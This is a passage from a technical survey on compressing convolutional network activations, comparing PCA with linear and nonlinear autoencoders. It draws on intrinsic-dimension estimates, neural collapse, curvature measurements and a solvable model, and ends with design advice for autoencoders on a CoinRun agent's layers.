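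Schulte and Rügamer propose that the estimates reflect how evenly variance is spread over linear directions. They measure this spread with an entropy,

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the PCA eigenvalues. The entropy is high when many directions have similar variance. From layer to layer it follows the dimension estimates closely in language models, and they report a strong connection in convolutional networks as well. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, arrives at something related from theory: applied to a Gaussian cloud, TwoNN leads to a measure of dimension that depends on how far the cloud extends along each axis.

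The Gaussian control counts against this being the whole explanation. The artificial cloud had the same eigenvalues as the VGG-16 activations, and therefore the same entropy, but its estimated intrinsic dimension was much higher. TwoNN's bias can't easily explain the difference, because it underestimates high dimensions more, which should narrow the gap between the two clouds. At least in that layer, then, the activations have structure that the covariance matrix does not capture, so there may be reason to look beyond PCA.

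The estimate of 18 dimensions describes the cloud at the spacing of the recorded points, and 18 coordinates may not be enough to locate a point. Other estimators can also give very different numbers for the same activations. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, remeasured AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on 500-image samples. Their method compares the distances and angles between neighbouring points with those in simulated clouds of known dimension. At the layer where the estimate peaked, one version gave between 17 and 37 dimensions, depending on the network, and another gave between 115 and 248. The versions differ only in whether the average angle has to match the simulation. The higher numbers may be nearer the truth, because a similar pair of versions gave 23 and 67 on artificial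 data with 70 dimensions, where some points were much further from the centre than others. A dimension estimate is therefore not a reliable way to set the latent width of an autoencoder.

### How many components a classifier needs

Rather than estimate dimension, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, asked how much useful information the leading components retain. They used a ResNet-18 that classified 92.5% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They recorded the output of the first pooling layer and of each of the eight residual blocks, scaled every activation to the same variance, and kept the first $k$ principal components. They then trained three simple classifiers on these components and tested them on new images:

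- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common class among its ten nearest neighbours
- a class-centre classifier, which picks the class with the nearest average
- a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with flat boundaries.

The nearest-neighbour and class-centre classifiers gained little from more than about 100 components at any layer. Up to the fourth block, the nearest-neighbour classifier got worse with more, probably because the extra components added differences between images that were mostly unrelated to class. But the support vector machine kept improving with more components, up to the full set of activations. The low-variance directions in these earlier blocks therefore contain information about the class, a possibility raised in the previous section. Distance-based classifiers can't make much use of it, since directions with little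 variance barely affect distances.

From the fifth block on, the three classifiers behaved almost identically. Their accuracy rose sharply within the first ten components and then stayed level. In the sixth to eighth blocks, two or three components were enough to reach 90% of the best accuracy, although they explained only 20% to 40% of the variance. Keeping enough components to explain 90% of the variance would have included many that these classifiers didn't need.

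Harley and colleagues infer that the curved surface found by Ansuini and colleagues lies in a fairly low-dimensional flat subspace that PCA can find. This inference goes somewhat further than the experiment, which tested only whether the principal components preserve an image's class. The components could do that and still lose an object's position or pose, which may be what differs between two regimes.

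### Neural collapse

Neural collapse probably explains why PCA handles the late blocks easily. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documents this pattern in image classifiers. As training continues, the last-layer activations of all images in a class converge toward the class average. The class averages, measured from their common centre, also become equal in length and separated by equal angles.

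Such an arrangement is a simplex, like the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. *Neural Collapse Terminus* (2023) gives the condition for $K$ classes with averages $e_1, \dots, e_K$ of length 1:

$$e_i^\top e_j = -\frac{1}{K-1} \quad \text{for } i \ne j$$

The class averages add up to zero, so they fit in a flat subspace of $K-1$ dimensions. If the classes are equally common, each direction in this subspace has the same variance. Fully collapsed activations for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, would therefore need nine components, each explaining one ninth of the variance. Two components would explain 22% and three would explain 33%, both within the 20% to 40% range that Harley and colleagues found. Two or three components can also keep ten tight clusters apart, just as a photograph of ten balls in a room usually shows all ten.

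Harley and colleagues inferred the collapse from the matching performance of their three classifiers, without directly measuring the spread within classes. They place the start of the collapse between the fourth and fifth blocks, well before the last layer.

Collapse suits PCA because it leaves a few compact clusters in a flat subspace rather than a long curved surface. But PCA needs more components when there are more classes. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a perfect simplex has 999 dimensions, and PCA needs 900 components to explain 90% of its variance, even though the simplex has no curvature.

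*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) notes that the standard definitions of collapse refer to the training data, so images from a changed regime may not fall near any class average. Collapse also shrinks variation within each class, so the leading components will mostly reflect the class, and a change of regime that doesn't affect the class could easily be missed.

### Direct measurements of curvature

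*Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* measured curvature directly. For each image, the researchers made 1,024 slightly altered versions by removing combinations of its ten faintest components. They passed these through the network, fitted a curved surface to the resulting activations at each layer, and averaged how sharply the surface bent. On this scale, a sphere of radius $r$ has a curvature of $1/r$.

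In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average curvature was 0.00016 for the input images. It jumped in the first block, stayed at roughly 0.1 through most of the network and rose to 3.0 at the output layer. Other ResNets and VGGs showed the same pattern, though on ImageNet the final jump was mild. So the activations lie on curved surfaces almost everywhere in the network, as Ansuini and colleagues supposed. Their main evidence was the relative gap between the number of principal components and the TwoNN estimate, but this gap did not correlate with curvature across layers.

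PCA can still work when curvature is high. The output layer is the most curved, but for CIFAR-10 it has only ten units, so ten principal components always reproduce its activations exactly. This layer is linear, so it cannot bend a flat surface, but it can sharpen an existing bend by squeezing the surface sideways. For example, shrinking the parabola $y = x^2/2$ to a tenth of its width raises the curvature at its bottom from 1 to 100.

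How much PCA loses depends on how far the cloud extends as well as on how sharply it bends. An arc with a curvature of 0.1 departs from a straight line by about 1% of its length if it is 1 unit long, and by about 12% if it is 10 units long. The 1,024 versions of an image look almost identical, so the measurements describe very short stretches of the surface and not how far it bends between two photographs or two positions of a coin. The method also uses the TwoNN estimate as the number of dimensions of the fitted surface, which looks like a serious weakness after the proof by Schulte and Rügamer. But when the researchers repeated the analysis on a ResNet-50 with other dimension estimators, the curvature profile hardly changed.

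In VGGs with random weights, curvature matched that of the trained networks for about the first half of the layers and then dropped to almost zero. Both kinds of network have ReLUs and pooling steps, so the curvature in the trained networks' late layers came from training and not simply from those operations.

### Structure in an untrained policy network

All of these networks classify images, while the CoinRun agent chooses actions. McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) studied a closer case in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*. They trained agents to pick up an object with a simulated robot arm. Some agents had a convolutional network that received camera images. Others had a small fully connected network that received short codes from a variational autoencoder already trained on camera images. The encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a probability distribution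 over codes.

For each type of agent, they recorded a layer of 64 activations during three successful attempts, projected it onto three principal components and coloured the points by reward. In both trained networks, moments with similar rewards lay close together. They then made the same plots for networks with random weights. The untrained convolutional network showed no such order, but with each of four ways of choosing the random weights, the untrained fully connected network looked about as well organised as the trained one. Its order must have come from the autoencoder's codes, since the network had learned nothing.

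The plots show that PCA can reveal structure in a policy network, but also that such structure isn't evidence of what the network has learned. A researcher who sees two regimes separate in a PCA plot should therefore make the same plot with an untrained copy of the network. The study is limited as evidence about convolutional activations because the 64 units form a fully connected layer even in the convolutional agent, and because the researchers judged the plots by eye without reporting how much variance the three components explained.

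### Where PCA is adequate, layer by layer

The case for PCA is strongest in the late layers of a classifier with few classes. A few components preserve the class there, and an autoencoder could improve on them only by capturing variation within a class.

In the early layers, about 100 principal components are enough to show which images lie near which, at least for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Keeping only two or three is doubtful, and so is concluding that some information is absent, because even low-ranked components contained information useful to the support vector machine.

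The layers where the dimension estimates peak are the hardest to judge. Even if the true dimension is unknown, estimates above 100 suggest that the activations vary in many directions. PCA with a few components will lose much of this variation, and an autoencoder with a few latent variables may do little better.

The last convolutional block of the CoinRun agent doesn't fit this scheme neatly. It comes late in the network, but the agent learns from reward and has no classes for its activations to collapse onto. A researcher could start by repeating the Gaussian control on the agent's frames. If TwoNN gives a much lower estimate for the real activations than for a Gaussian sample with the same covariance, the activations have structure that PCA cannot describe but an autoencoder might. If the estimates are similar, the case for an autoencoder is weak.

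## How a nonlinear autoencoder goes beyond PCA

Activations may have curved structure that PCA cannot describe. An autoencoder needs a nonlinear decoder to reconstruct this structure more accurately than PCA does at the same latent width. With a linear decoder, it can at best match PCA's accuracy, even if its encoder is nonlinear.

### A linear autoencoder finds PCA's subspace

Suppose each half of the autoencoder is a single matrix. The encoder $B$ turns a centred activation vector into $k$ numbers and the decoder $A$ turns these back into $d$ numbers, so $\hat{x} = ABx$. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, worked out the whole error surface of such a network. If the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are positive and all different, exactly one product $AB$ minimises the error, and it is PCA's projection:

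$$AB = U_k U_k^\top$$

The gradient of the error is also zero at other points, such as the projections onto any other set of $k$ eigenvectors, where the average error is the sum of the eigenvalues left out. These are all saddle points, so the error still falls in some direction. In the example with two units and eigenvalues of 4.5 and 0.5, the average error is 0.5 at the minimum and 4.5 at the saddle. With 4,096 activations and two latent numbers, there are more than 8 million such saddles but no local minimum other than the global one. Training could in principle stall at a saddle, though Baldi and Hornik thought this unlikely in practice.

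The best product is unique, but its two factors are not. For any invertible $k \times k$ matrix $C$, the choice

$$A = U_k C, \qquad B = C^{-1} U_k^\top$$

gives the same reconstructions, because $C$ cancels. Baldi and Hornik expected training from random weights to end with a rather "random" looking $C$. They thought this was the main reason why earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with PCA: the hidden units shared the work about evenly, whereas the first principal component always has the most variance.

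This ambiguity affects comparisons between regimes. If $C^{-1}$ happens to stretch the second latent number tenfold, a difference between two regimes along that axis looks ten times as large, although the reconstructions are the same. For a linear autoencoder, there is a simple remedy. Chen describes orthogonalising the decoder's columns, which changes the basis but not the subspace. This gives $A = QR$, where the columns of $Q$ have unit length and are at right angles. If $Rz$ replaces $z$ as the code, distances between codes equal distances between reconstructions, and an ordinary PCA of these $k$ numbers recovers the principal axes.

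A penalty during training can also make the principal directions recoverable. Kunin and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, penalized the sum of the squared weights and proved that a singular value decomposition of the decoder then gives them. The latent axes can still be rotated. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) prevents this rotation by using a different penalty strength for each latent number.

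According to *PCAE* (2026), such schemes do not extend to nonlinear autoencoders, where the leftover variance cannot be assigned to separate orthogonal directions. The ambiguity is also much greater there, because the encoder can end by applying any invertible function $g$ to the code, and the decoder can start by undoing it, without changing the reconstructions. Reconstruction error therefore does not determine the scale of a nonlinear latent axis, or even which codes lie next to each other.

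### Why a nonlinear encoder is not enough

If the decoder is linear, so that $\hat{x} = b + A\,q(x)$, the autoencoder cannot have a lower error than PCA on the data used to fit both. This holds for any encoder $q$, including a deep convolutional network.

1. Every reconstruction lies in the flat set of points $b + Az$, which has at most $k$ dimensions, so the error of each $x$ is at least its squared distance from that set.
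2. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no flat set of $k$ dimensions has a smaller total squared distance from the data than PCA's.

A different flat set might fit new frames better than PCA's. But the best encoder for any flat set is the perpendicular projection onto it, which is linear up to a constant, so the nonlinearity still doesn't improve reconstruction.

Bourlard and Kamp (1988), in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, reached this conclusion for networks with one hidden layer and a linear output, and explained how a nonlinear hidden layer can match PCA. The sigmoid, then the usual choice, is almost linear near zero, at about $1/2 + x/4$, so a network with small encoder weights and correspondingly large decoder weights can approximate PCA as closely as desired. ReLU units can match PCA exactly on any finite set of frames if their biases are large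 enough to keep them active on all of them.

Bourlard and Kamp tried this with five hidden units on 60 vectors of 16 numbers each, taken from speech recordings. When they started from the PCA solution, training could not lower the error. When they started from random weights, training kept ending in local minima with higher errors, so the nonlinear function had only made the optimum harder to find.

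This design is still in use. Zhao (2017), in *Neural Component Analysis for Fault Detection*, combined a neural network as encoder with a linear decoder whose columns $B$ are orthonormal, and fitted both to measurements from normal operation of a simulated chemical plant. The method starts with PCA's directions as $B$, trains the encoder $g$, recomputes $B$, and repeats. For a fixed $B$, the error splits into two parts:

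$$\|x - B\,g(x)\|^2 = \|x - BB^\top x\|^2 + \|B^\top x - g(x)\|^2$$

The encoder affects only the second part, which is zero when $g(x) = B^\top x$. So the best encoder in the first round is PCA, and recomputing $B$ from it changes nothing. Zhao reports that the method detected faults better than its competitors. If so, the advantage over PCA cannot come from a closer fit to the normal data. It may come from how an imperfectly trained encoder responds to unusual data, but that would need a separate test.

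### A better decoder for the same code

The reverse combination, a linear encoder with a nonlinear decoder, can beat PCA. *Greedy construction of quadratic manifolds for nonlinear dimensionality reduction* (2024) keeps a linear projection $z = V^\top x$ as the encoder and adds a correction $H$ to the decoder:

$$\hat{x} = Vz + H(z)$$

The correction depends only on $z$, so it can restore what the encoder discarded only to the extent that $z$ predicts it.

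In the earlier pair of ReLU units, $z$ predicts it perfectly. The first principal component there is $z = x/\sqrt{2}$, and a decoder with two ReLU units recovers both activations from it exactly:

$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\sqrt{2}\,z), \qquad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-\sqrt{2}\,z)$$

The code is the same number as before, but the unexplained variance falls from 27% to zero. Despite this perfect reconstruction, the autoencoder is no more useful than this principal component for comparing regimes. A nonlinear encoder becomes useful when the decoder cannot reconstruct the input from any linear projection, or when the linear projection mixes in too much noise.

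*Nonlinear manifold approximation using compositional polynomial networks* (2025) points out that if all of a decoder's outputs lie in a flat space of $N$ dimensions, its error cannot be lower than that of the best flat approximation with $N$ dimensions. This limit also applies to an ordinary neural decoder that ends in a linear layer. If the last hidden layer has 32 units, the outputs span at most 32 dimensions around a constant, so the decoder's error on the fitted data cannot be lower than that of PCA with 32 components. Even with a very short code, the last hidden layer therefore has to be wide if PCA needs many components to explain the activations.

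### The moving spot, solved by hand

For 8 by 8 feature maps with a single bright cell, one principal component explains only 1.6% of the variance, but an autoencoder can reconstruct every map exactly from one latent number.

Number the cells from 1 to 64, row by row, and let the code be the number of the bright cell. The encoder for this is linear:

$$z = \sum_{j=1}^{64} j\,a_j$$

Only one $a_j$ is 1 and the others are 0, so the sum picks out the right number. The decoder needs, for each cell $j$, a function that equals 1 at $z=j$ and 0 at every other whole number. A hat function does this. It rises in a straight line from 0 at $j-1$ to 1 at $j$ and falls back to 0 at $j+1$, and three ReLUs are enough to build it:

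$$h_j(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z-j+1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-j) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z-j-1)$$

For cell 9, the code $z = 9$ gives $1 - 0 + 0 = 1$, $z = 10$ gives $2 - 2 + 0 = 0$, and $z = 11$ gives $3 - 4 + 1 = 0$. When $z < 8$, all three ReLUs output 0.

Neighbouring hat functions can share their ReLUs, so with a constant for the first cell, 63 different ReLUs are enough for the whole decoder, which contains all the autoencoder's nonlinearity. The bound on the last hidden layer makes 63 the minimum, because the 64 maps span 63 dimensions around their mean.

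The reconstruction is perfect, but distances between codes poorly reflect distances between cells. Cell 8 is at the right end of the top row and cell 9 is at the left end of the row below, so they are about seven cells apart, yet their codes differ by only 1. Cells 1 and 9 are adjacent, but their codes differ by 8. The decoder can also output a map that never occurs when given a value halfway between two codes. At $z = 8.5$, it draws two half-bright spots near opposite edges of the map.

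Any numbering of the cells, not just row by row, gives zero error with the same kind of encoder and decoder. There are $64!$ such numberings, or about $10^{89}$.

Two latent numbers allow a better solution. Let the encoder compute the row $r$ and the column $c$ of the bright cell, again by weighted sums. The decoder can combine two sets of hats:

$$\hat{a}_{i,j} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(h_i(r) + h_j(c) - 1\big)$$

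This equals 1 if both the row and column match, and 0 otherwise. The error is again zero, but the codes for cells 1 and 9 are now 1 apart and those for cells 8 and 9 are about 7 apart, as on the map.

### Same error, different neighbours

The choice between these two codes could change the result of a comparison between regimes. Suppose a coin produces the bright cell, which is always in column 8 in the normal regime and always in column 1 in the changed regime, with every row equally likely. The row-and-column code separates the regimes completely, because its second number is 8 in the normal regime and 1 in the changed one.

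With the single number, the codes are 8, 16, ..., 64 in the normal regime and 1, 9, ..., 57 in the changed regime. Their averages are 36 and 29, but the standard deviation within each regime is about 18, so a researcher who looked at averages or histograms could easily conclude that the regimes hardly differ. The code still contains all the information, but the two regimes alternate along the axis, so a classifier needs 15 cut-off points to separate them.

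Two latent numbers do not guarantee the orderly arrangement either, because a decoder with enough units can also reconstruct the activations from 64 codes scattered randomly over the plane. The training data do not favour rows and columns, since the 64 activation vectors are all equally far apart. Any preference would have to come from the network, for instance from convolutional layers, which treat adjacent cells differently from distant ones.

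A smooth spot that spills over into neighbouring cells is more realistic, and here the data do help, because nearby positions produce similar activations. An encoder made of linear maps and ReLUs is continuous, so as the spot moves gradually, its code must also change gradually. A single latent number can then no longer reconstruct every position exactly. Let the spot travel once around a circle on the map, and let $f(\theta)$ be its code at angle $\theta$. The difference $f(\theta) - f(\theta + 180°)$ changes sign over half a turn, so it is zero at some angle. At that angle, two positions on opposite sides of the circle have the same code, so the decoder returns the same map for both and at least one reconstruction is wrong.

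This rules out zero error but not a very low average error. A sufficiently steep encoder could sweep across the map in narrow strips and confine its large errors to the thin bands between them. This would require extreme weights, and ordinary training may never find them, but a low average error does not rule out such an encoder.

Finite data weaken the guarantee further. Projecting any 10,000 distinct frames onto almost any direction in activation space gives 10,000 distinct values. A decoder with roughly 10,000 ReLUs can map each value back to its frame by connecting the frames with straight segments in the order of their projections. An autoencoder with a latent width of one can therefore have zero error on those frames, however many coordinates the underlying surface has. It would usually reconstruct new frames badly, so a researcher has to measure the error on frames not used in training.

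These constructions show that good weights exist, but not that training will find them. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that nonlinear autoencoders are more flexible but have a non-convex error surface, so gradient-based training generally finds only a local minimum. Baldi and Hornik's proof that no such minima exist covers only linear networks. If a nonlinear autoencoder does worse than PCA, its training may therefore have failed, so the result is weak evidence that the activations are flat.

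### A hidden factor that PCA cannot see

In the examples so far, codes with equal error preserved different information. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the representation with more information has the higher error.

Their data are synthetic. Two directions $u$ and $v$ in a space of $d$ dimensions stay fixed, and each data point has two hidden numbers, $\lambda$ and $\nu$, both with mean zero:

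$$x = \lambda\,\frac{u}{\sqrt{d}} + S\left(\nu\,\frac{v}{\sqrt{d}} + z\right)$$

Here $z$ is random noise with variance 1 in every direction. The matrix $S$ shrinks the data along $v$ until the variance there is also 1, the same as that of the noise. If $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = I + \mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]\,\frac{uu^\top}{d}$$

The direction $u$ has extra variance, but $v$ no longer appears in the formula. PCA finds $u$ as its first component and has no basis for choosing among the remaining directions, so keeping a few more components doesn't help find $v$.

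Two variables can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. In the main experiment, $\lambda$ follows a standard normal distribution, and $\nu$ is $-\sqrt{2}$ if $\lambda$ lies between about −0.67 and 0.67 and $+\sqrt{2}$ otherwise. So $\lambda$ determines $\nu$, but their correlation is zero because $\nu$ is the same for $\lambda$ and $-\lambda$. The two principal components of the ReLU pair have a similar dependence, but PCA finds both because that example has no noise.

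Conde Mendes and colleagues describe the type of dependence by a correlation exponent $k^*$, the smallest whole number $m$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda^m \nu] \neq 0$$

An exponent of 1 corresponds to ordinary correlation, which PCA can detect. In the example, $\mathbb{E}[\lambda\nu] = 0$ but $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2\nu]$ is about 1.2, so the exponent is 2.

The autoencoder is the smallest possible one. It has a single hidden unit and uses the same weight vector $w$ to encode and decode:

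$$\hat{x} = \frac{w}{\sqrt{d}}\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{w^\top x}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

In the experiment, training with a linear $\sigma$ makes $w$ point along the first principal component, so it finds $u$ but overlaps with $v$ no more than it would by chance. With some nonlinear functions, $w$ also tilts towards $v$.

The reason is visible in the error. Let $h = w^\top x/\sqrt{d}$ be the unit's input, and fix the length of $w$ at $\sqrt{d}$. The expected error is then

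$$\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(h)^2 - 2h\,\sigma(h)\right]$$

so $w$ matters only through the second term. For a linear unit, the bracket is $-h^2$, and its average depends only on the variance of $h$. For a ReLU, it is $-h^2$ when $h$ is positive and zero otherwise, so it also depends on whether the distribution of $h$ is lopsided. If $w$ tilts from $u$ towards $v$, the dependence between $\lambda$ and $\nu$ makes $h$ lopsided, and a tilt in the right direction lowers the error.

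The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) gives a bracket that is the same for $h$ and $-h$, so it cannot detect lopsidedness, but it can detect a dependence with an exponent of 3, which affects the fourth power of $h$. The ReLU does not detect this fourth-power effect. The table shows what Conde Mendes and colleagues predict for the early phase of training with unlimited data. ELU, Swish and GELU are variants of the ReLU.

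| Function $\sigma$ | Finds $v$ if the exponent is 2 | Finds $v$ if the exponent is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | no | no |
| Quadratic | no | no |
| ReLU | yes | not always |
| tanh | not always | yes |
| ELU, Swish, sigmoid, GELU | yes | yes |

The quadratic function fails to find even $u$ in that phase. "Not always" means the function fails for at least some distributions of $\lambda$ and $\nu$ with that exponent. The positive results hold for the chosen length of $w$, and a different length can change them.

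Training finds $u$ first and then $v$. A random starting vector has an overlap of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with either direction. The overlap with $u$ grows exponentially at first, because $u$ has extra variance. When the exponent is 2, the pull towards $v$ is proportional to the square of the overlap with $u$, so it becomes noticeable only once the unit has begun to align with $u$.

Simulations with 2,000 dimensions and limited data agreed with these predictions. Every nonlinear function the researchers compared needed more data than PCA to begin finding even $u$. In this example, PCA can begin to find $u$ once there are more data points than dimensions. For a layer with 4,096 activations and equally strong signals, PCA would need more than 4,096 independent frames, and successive frames from one CoinRun level are far from independent.

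### Why the better representation has the higher error

The one-unit autoencoder's decoder is linear because it multiplies a single number by a fixed vector. The reconstructions all lie on a line, so by the bound above the autoencoder's error cannot be lower than PCA's. When $w$ tilts towards $v$, it moves away from the best line, which PCA finds. The tilt occurs because it reduces the ReLU unit's error, which was higher than PCA's to begin with.

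Conde Mendes and colleagues found that the linear autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction error on both the training data and new data. They then used the sign of $x^\top w$, where $w$ is the learned direction, to predict a label, the sign of $x^\top v$. The linear autoencoder did no better than chance, whereas the ReLU and ELU units did substantially better. Even between these two nonlinear units, lower reconstruction error did not mean better prediction. The ReLU unit had the higher error but, with enough data, predicted the label more accurately.

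The differences in error are very small. In 2,000 dimensions, the average squared length of a data point is 2,001. PCA with one component lowers the expected error to 1,999, and any one-unit autoencoder can reach 2,001 by setting its weights to zero. Their lowest errors can therefore differ by at most 2, or 0.1% of the total. Nearly all the error is noise that no compressor with one latent number could reconstruct.

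The label test may also understate what PCA retains. PCA's single number is $\lambda$ plus noise, and $\nu$ depends on the size of $\lambda$, so predicting the label from the absolute value of PCA's number, instead of its sign, would do better than chance. PCA therefore keeps some information about $\nu$ as long as this dependence holds, although it has none about the direction of $v$.

It may not hold in a changed regime. Suppose that $\lambda$ reflects how far the CoinRun agent is through a level and $\nu$ reflects the coin. In the normal regime the coin is always at the end, so $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are dependent. If the changed regime breaks this dependence without changing the distribution of $\lambda$, the distribution of PCA's number stays the same. But the input to a unit that has tilted towards $v$ contains both $\lambda$ and $\nu$, so the distribution of that input would change. This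 is the most promising use of the result for comparing regimes, though nobody can tell in advance whether real activations have such a dependence.

The conflict between error and representation also depends on the linear decoder. In this model, a nonlinear decoder could use PCA's number to estimate the component of $x$ along $v$ and add that estimate to the reconstruction. Its error would be lower than PCA's, and $v$ would appear in its weights, so lowering the error would also improve the representation. For the distribution in the main experiment, however, the error would fall by only about 0.07 out of 1,999, and training on a limited number of frames could easily miss such a small gain.

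The results therefore do not carry over directly to the deep autoencoders researchers would use on convolutional layers. Conde Mendes and colleagues name the single unit and the specific kind of dependence as limitations. They also simulated a network with a second hidden unit, still with a linear decoder. The second unit lowered the error for every function they tried and widened the gap between linear and nonlinear units, but it slightly weakened the alignment with the hidden directions.

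### What reconstruction error can decide

If the autoencoder has a much lower error than PCA at the same latent width, on frames that neither method used for fitting, that is good evidence that it has found structure outside PCA's flat subspace. It is weaker evidence that the code is suitable for comparing regimes, because an autoencoder can reconstruct frames perfectly from a code that scatters neighbouring positions. An autoencoder with slightly higher error than PCA can also capture a factor that PCA missed. Small differences in error are a poor basis for choosing a compressor in a layer where noise or scenery accounts for most of the variance.

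Conde Mendes and colleagues recommend testing a representation on a task, which needs only a small set of labelled examples. In CoinRun, a researcher can take the coin's position from the game's internal state and check how well a simple predictor recovers it from each code. The researcher should also test the full activations this way. If the predictor cannot recover the position from those either, the problem may be the layer or the predictor, and a different compressor is unlikely to help.

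## Building an autoencoder for a convolutional layer

The most complete worked example of an autoencoder for convolutional activations comes from factory inspection. In *DFR*, Yang, Shi and Qi (2020) trained an autoencoder on the activations that a pretrained image classifier produces for photographs of defect-free products. They then flagged photographs whose activations the autoencoder reconstructed badly. A researcher studying the CoinRun agent has to make most of the same choices, several of them before any training.

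### Preparing the activations

Work on factory inspection often uses middle layers. *Revisiting Deep Feature Reconstruction for Logical and Structural Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Patra and Ben Taieb, 2024) takes two from a residual network, because early layers capture generic image features and late ones are often biased towards the classes the network was trained on. The CoinRun agent was not trained on classes, so this concern about late layers does not apply to it. To find where information about the coin gets lost, it makes sense to fit a separate autoencoder to each of the agent's three blocks. Starting with the last block takes the least compute, since at double width the first block outputs 32,768 activations, eight times as many as the last.

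**Before or after the ReLU.** Recording activations after the ReLU gives the autoencoder the numbers that later layers receive and avoids penalizing errors that don't affect them. For example, if a unit outputs −3 before the ReLU and the autoencoder reconstructs it as −1, the squared error increases by 4, although the ReLU turns both numbers into zero. However, the ReLU also adds bends to the activation cloud and fills the data with exact zeros. A decoder that ends in a ReLU can reproduce those zeros, but if the input to one of its final ReLUs starts out negative for every frame, that output gets no gradient and can stay at zero permanently. Yang and colleagues recorded after the ReLU and ended the decoder with a linear layer. In the usual Impala code, the last block ends with a shortcut connection, and a ReLU follows just before the fully connected layer. The output of that ReLU is the place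 to record.

**Scale.** If some channels have much larger activations than others, they dominate the squared error. Patra and Ben Taieb standardise each channel with its mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $s_c$ over the normal images:

$$\tilde a_{c,i,j} = \frac{a_{c,i,j}-\mu_c}{s_c}$$

Standardising each of the 4,096 activations separately is riskier. A unit that outputs 1 in one frame out of 10,000 and 0 in the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so scaling turns that 1 into about 100. A unit that is never active has a standard deviation of zero, so it cannot be standardised. Sharing one standard deviation among a channel's 64 cells mostly avoids these problems, although a channel that is inactive throughout the normal regime still needs a small constant added to $s_c$. PCA should use the same scaled data, or the two methods' errors will not be comparable.

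Researchers should split the frames by level, keeping all frames from a level in the same group, because successive frames of a game are nearly identical. If they randomly assign 80% of the frames to training instead, a held-out frame has a 96% chance of having at least one adjacent frame in the training set. An autoencoder that has memorised its training frames would then appear to generalise. Three groups of levels are better than two: one for fitting the weights, one for choosing the latent width and when to stop training, and one for measuring the final error. The means and standard deviations should come from the first group only.

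### Three architectures for 4,096 activations

The table compares three designs for the last block. The weight counts leave out biases.

| Design | Weights | Numbers in the code | Position in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layers, 4,096–512–16–512–4,096 | 4,210,688 | 16 | No grid; the network has to learn how to represent position |
| One 1 by 1 convolution each way, 64 to 16 channels and back | 2,048 | 1,024 | Keeps all 64 cells |
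| Two strided convolutions each way, 64 to 32 to 4 channels and back | 39,168 | 16 | Keeps a 2 by 2 grid |

The dense network connects every activation to every unit of the next layer. Its 16 numbers can in principle encode an object's exact position, but each cell has its own weights, so what the network learns about a coin in one cell does not carry over to other cells. It also has about 64 times as many weights as PCA needs for 16 directions, so it can easily overfit a few thousand frames.

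A 1 by 1 convolution applies the same small matrix at each of the 64 positions, compressing 64 channels to 16 without changing the grid. Because all positions share the matrix, 10,000 frames supply 640,000 training vectors, and an object gets the same 16-number code wherever it appears. The drawback is that the full code is still long, at 1,024 numbers per frame compared with the original 4,096, and a coin that moves by one cell still changes different coordinates. Averaging the code over all positions would reduce it to 16 numbers but discard all information about position.

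This network has 2,048 weights. Its decoder is a single linear layer, so it cannot reconstruct the 64 channels better than PCA with 16 components. A nonlinear version needs hidden layers. The design by Yang and colleagues has six 1 by 1 convolutions, which for this block would have 40, 32, 16, 32, 40 and 64 output channels. That takes 8,704 weights, which is still very few.

The strided network slides 3 by 3 kernels across the grid two cells at a time, so the grid shrinks from 8 by 8 to 4 by 4 and then to 2 by 2. The last layer has four channels, so the code has 16 numbers, four for each position on the 2 by 2 grid. Each position corresponds to a part of the frame, and its four numbers have to represent any finer detail. If an object moves four cells (32 pixels), its code moves one position, apart from edge effects. If it moves less, the numbers themselves change. This network is probably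 the best first choice for the CoinRun agent, because it shares weights across positions and still gives a short code.

The dense and strided networks both have 512 numbers in their last hidden layer. If PCA's error is still high with 512 components, that layer should be wider.

### Choosing the latent width

The simplest way to choose the latent width is to plot held-out error at widths such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, with PCA on the same plot. A single PCA fit covers every width, but an autoencoder needs a new training run for each. If the autoencoder's error at width 4 matches PCA's at width 16, the activations contain structure that PCA cannot describe compactly. If the curves coincide, the autoencoder reconstructs the activations no better than PCA despite the extra training.

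Whether an autoencoder beats PCA can depend on whether both have the same width. One exercise by Fuge fits an autoencoder with a single latent number to the curve described earlier, which has one coordinate but winds through three dimensions. After 10,000 training steps, the autoencoder leaves about 9% of the variance unexplained. The curve's formula implies that one principal component leaves about 47% and two leave about 6%. The autoencoder therefore does much better than PCA with one component but worse than PCA with two. One latent number should be enough for a near-perfect fit, so either the training or the small hidden layers, with five units each, must have limited the fit.

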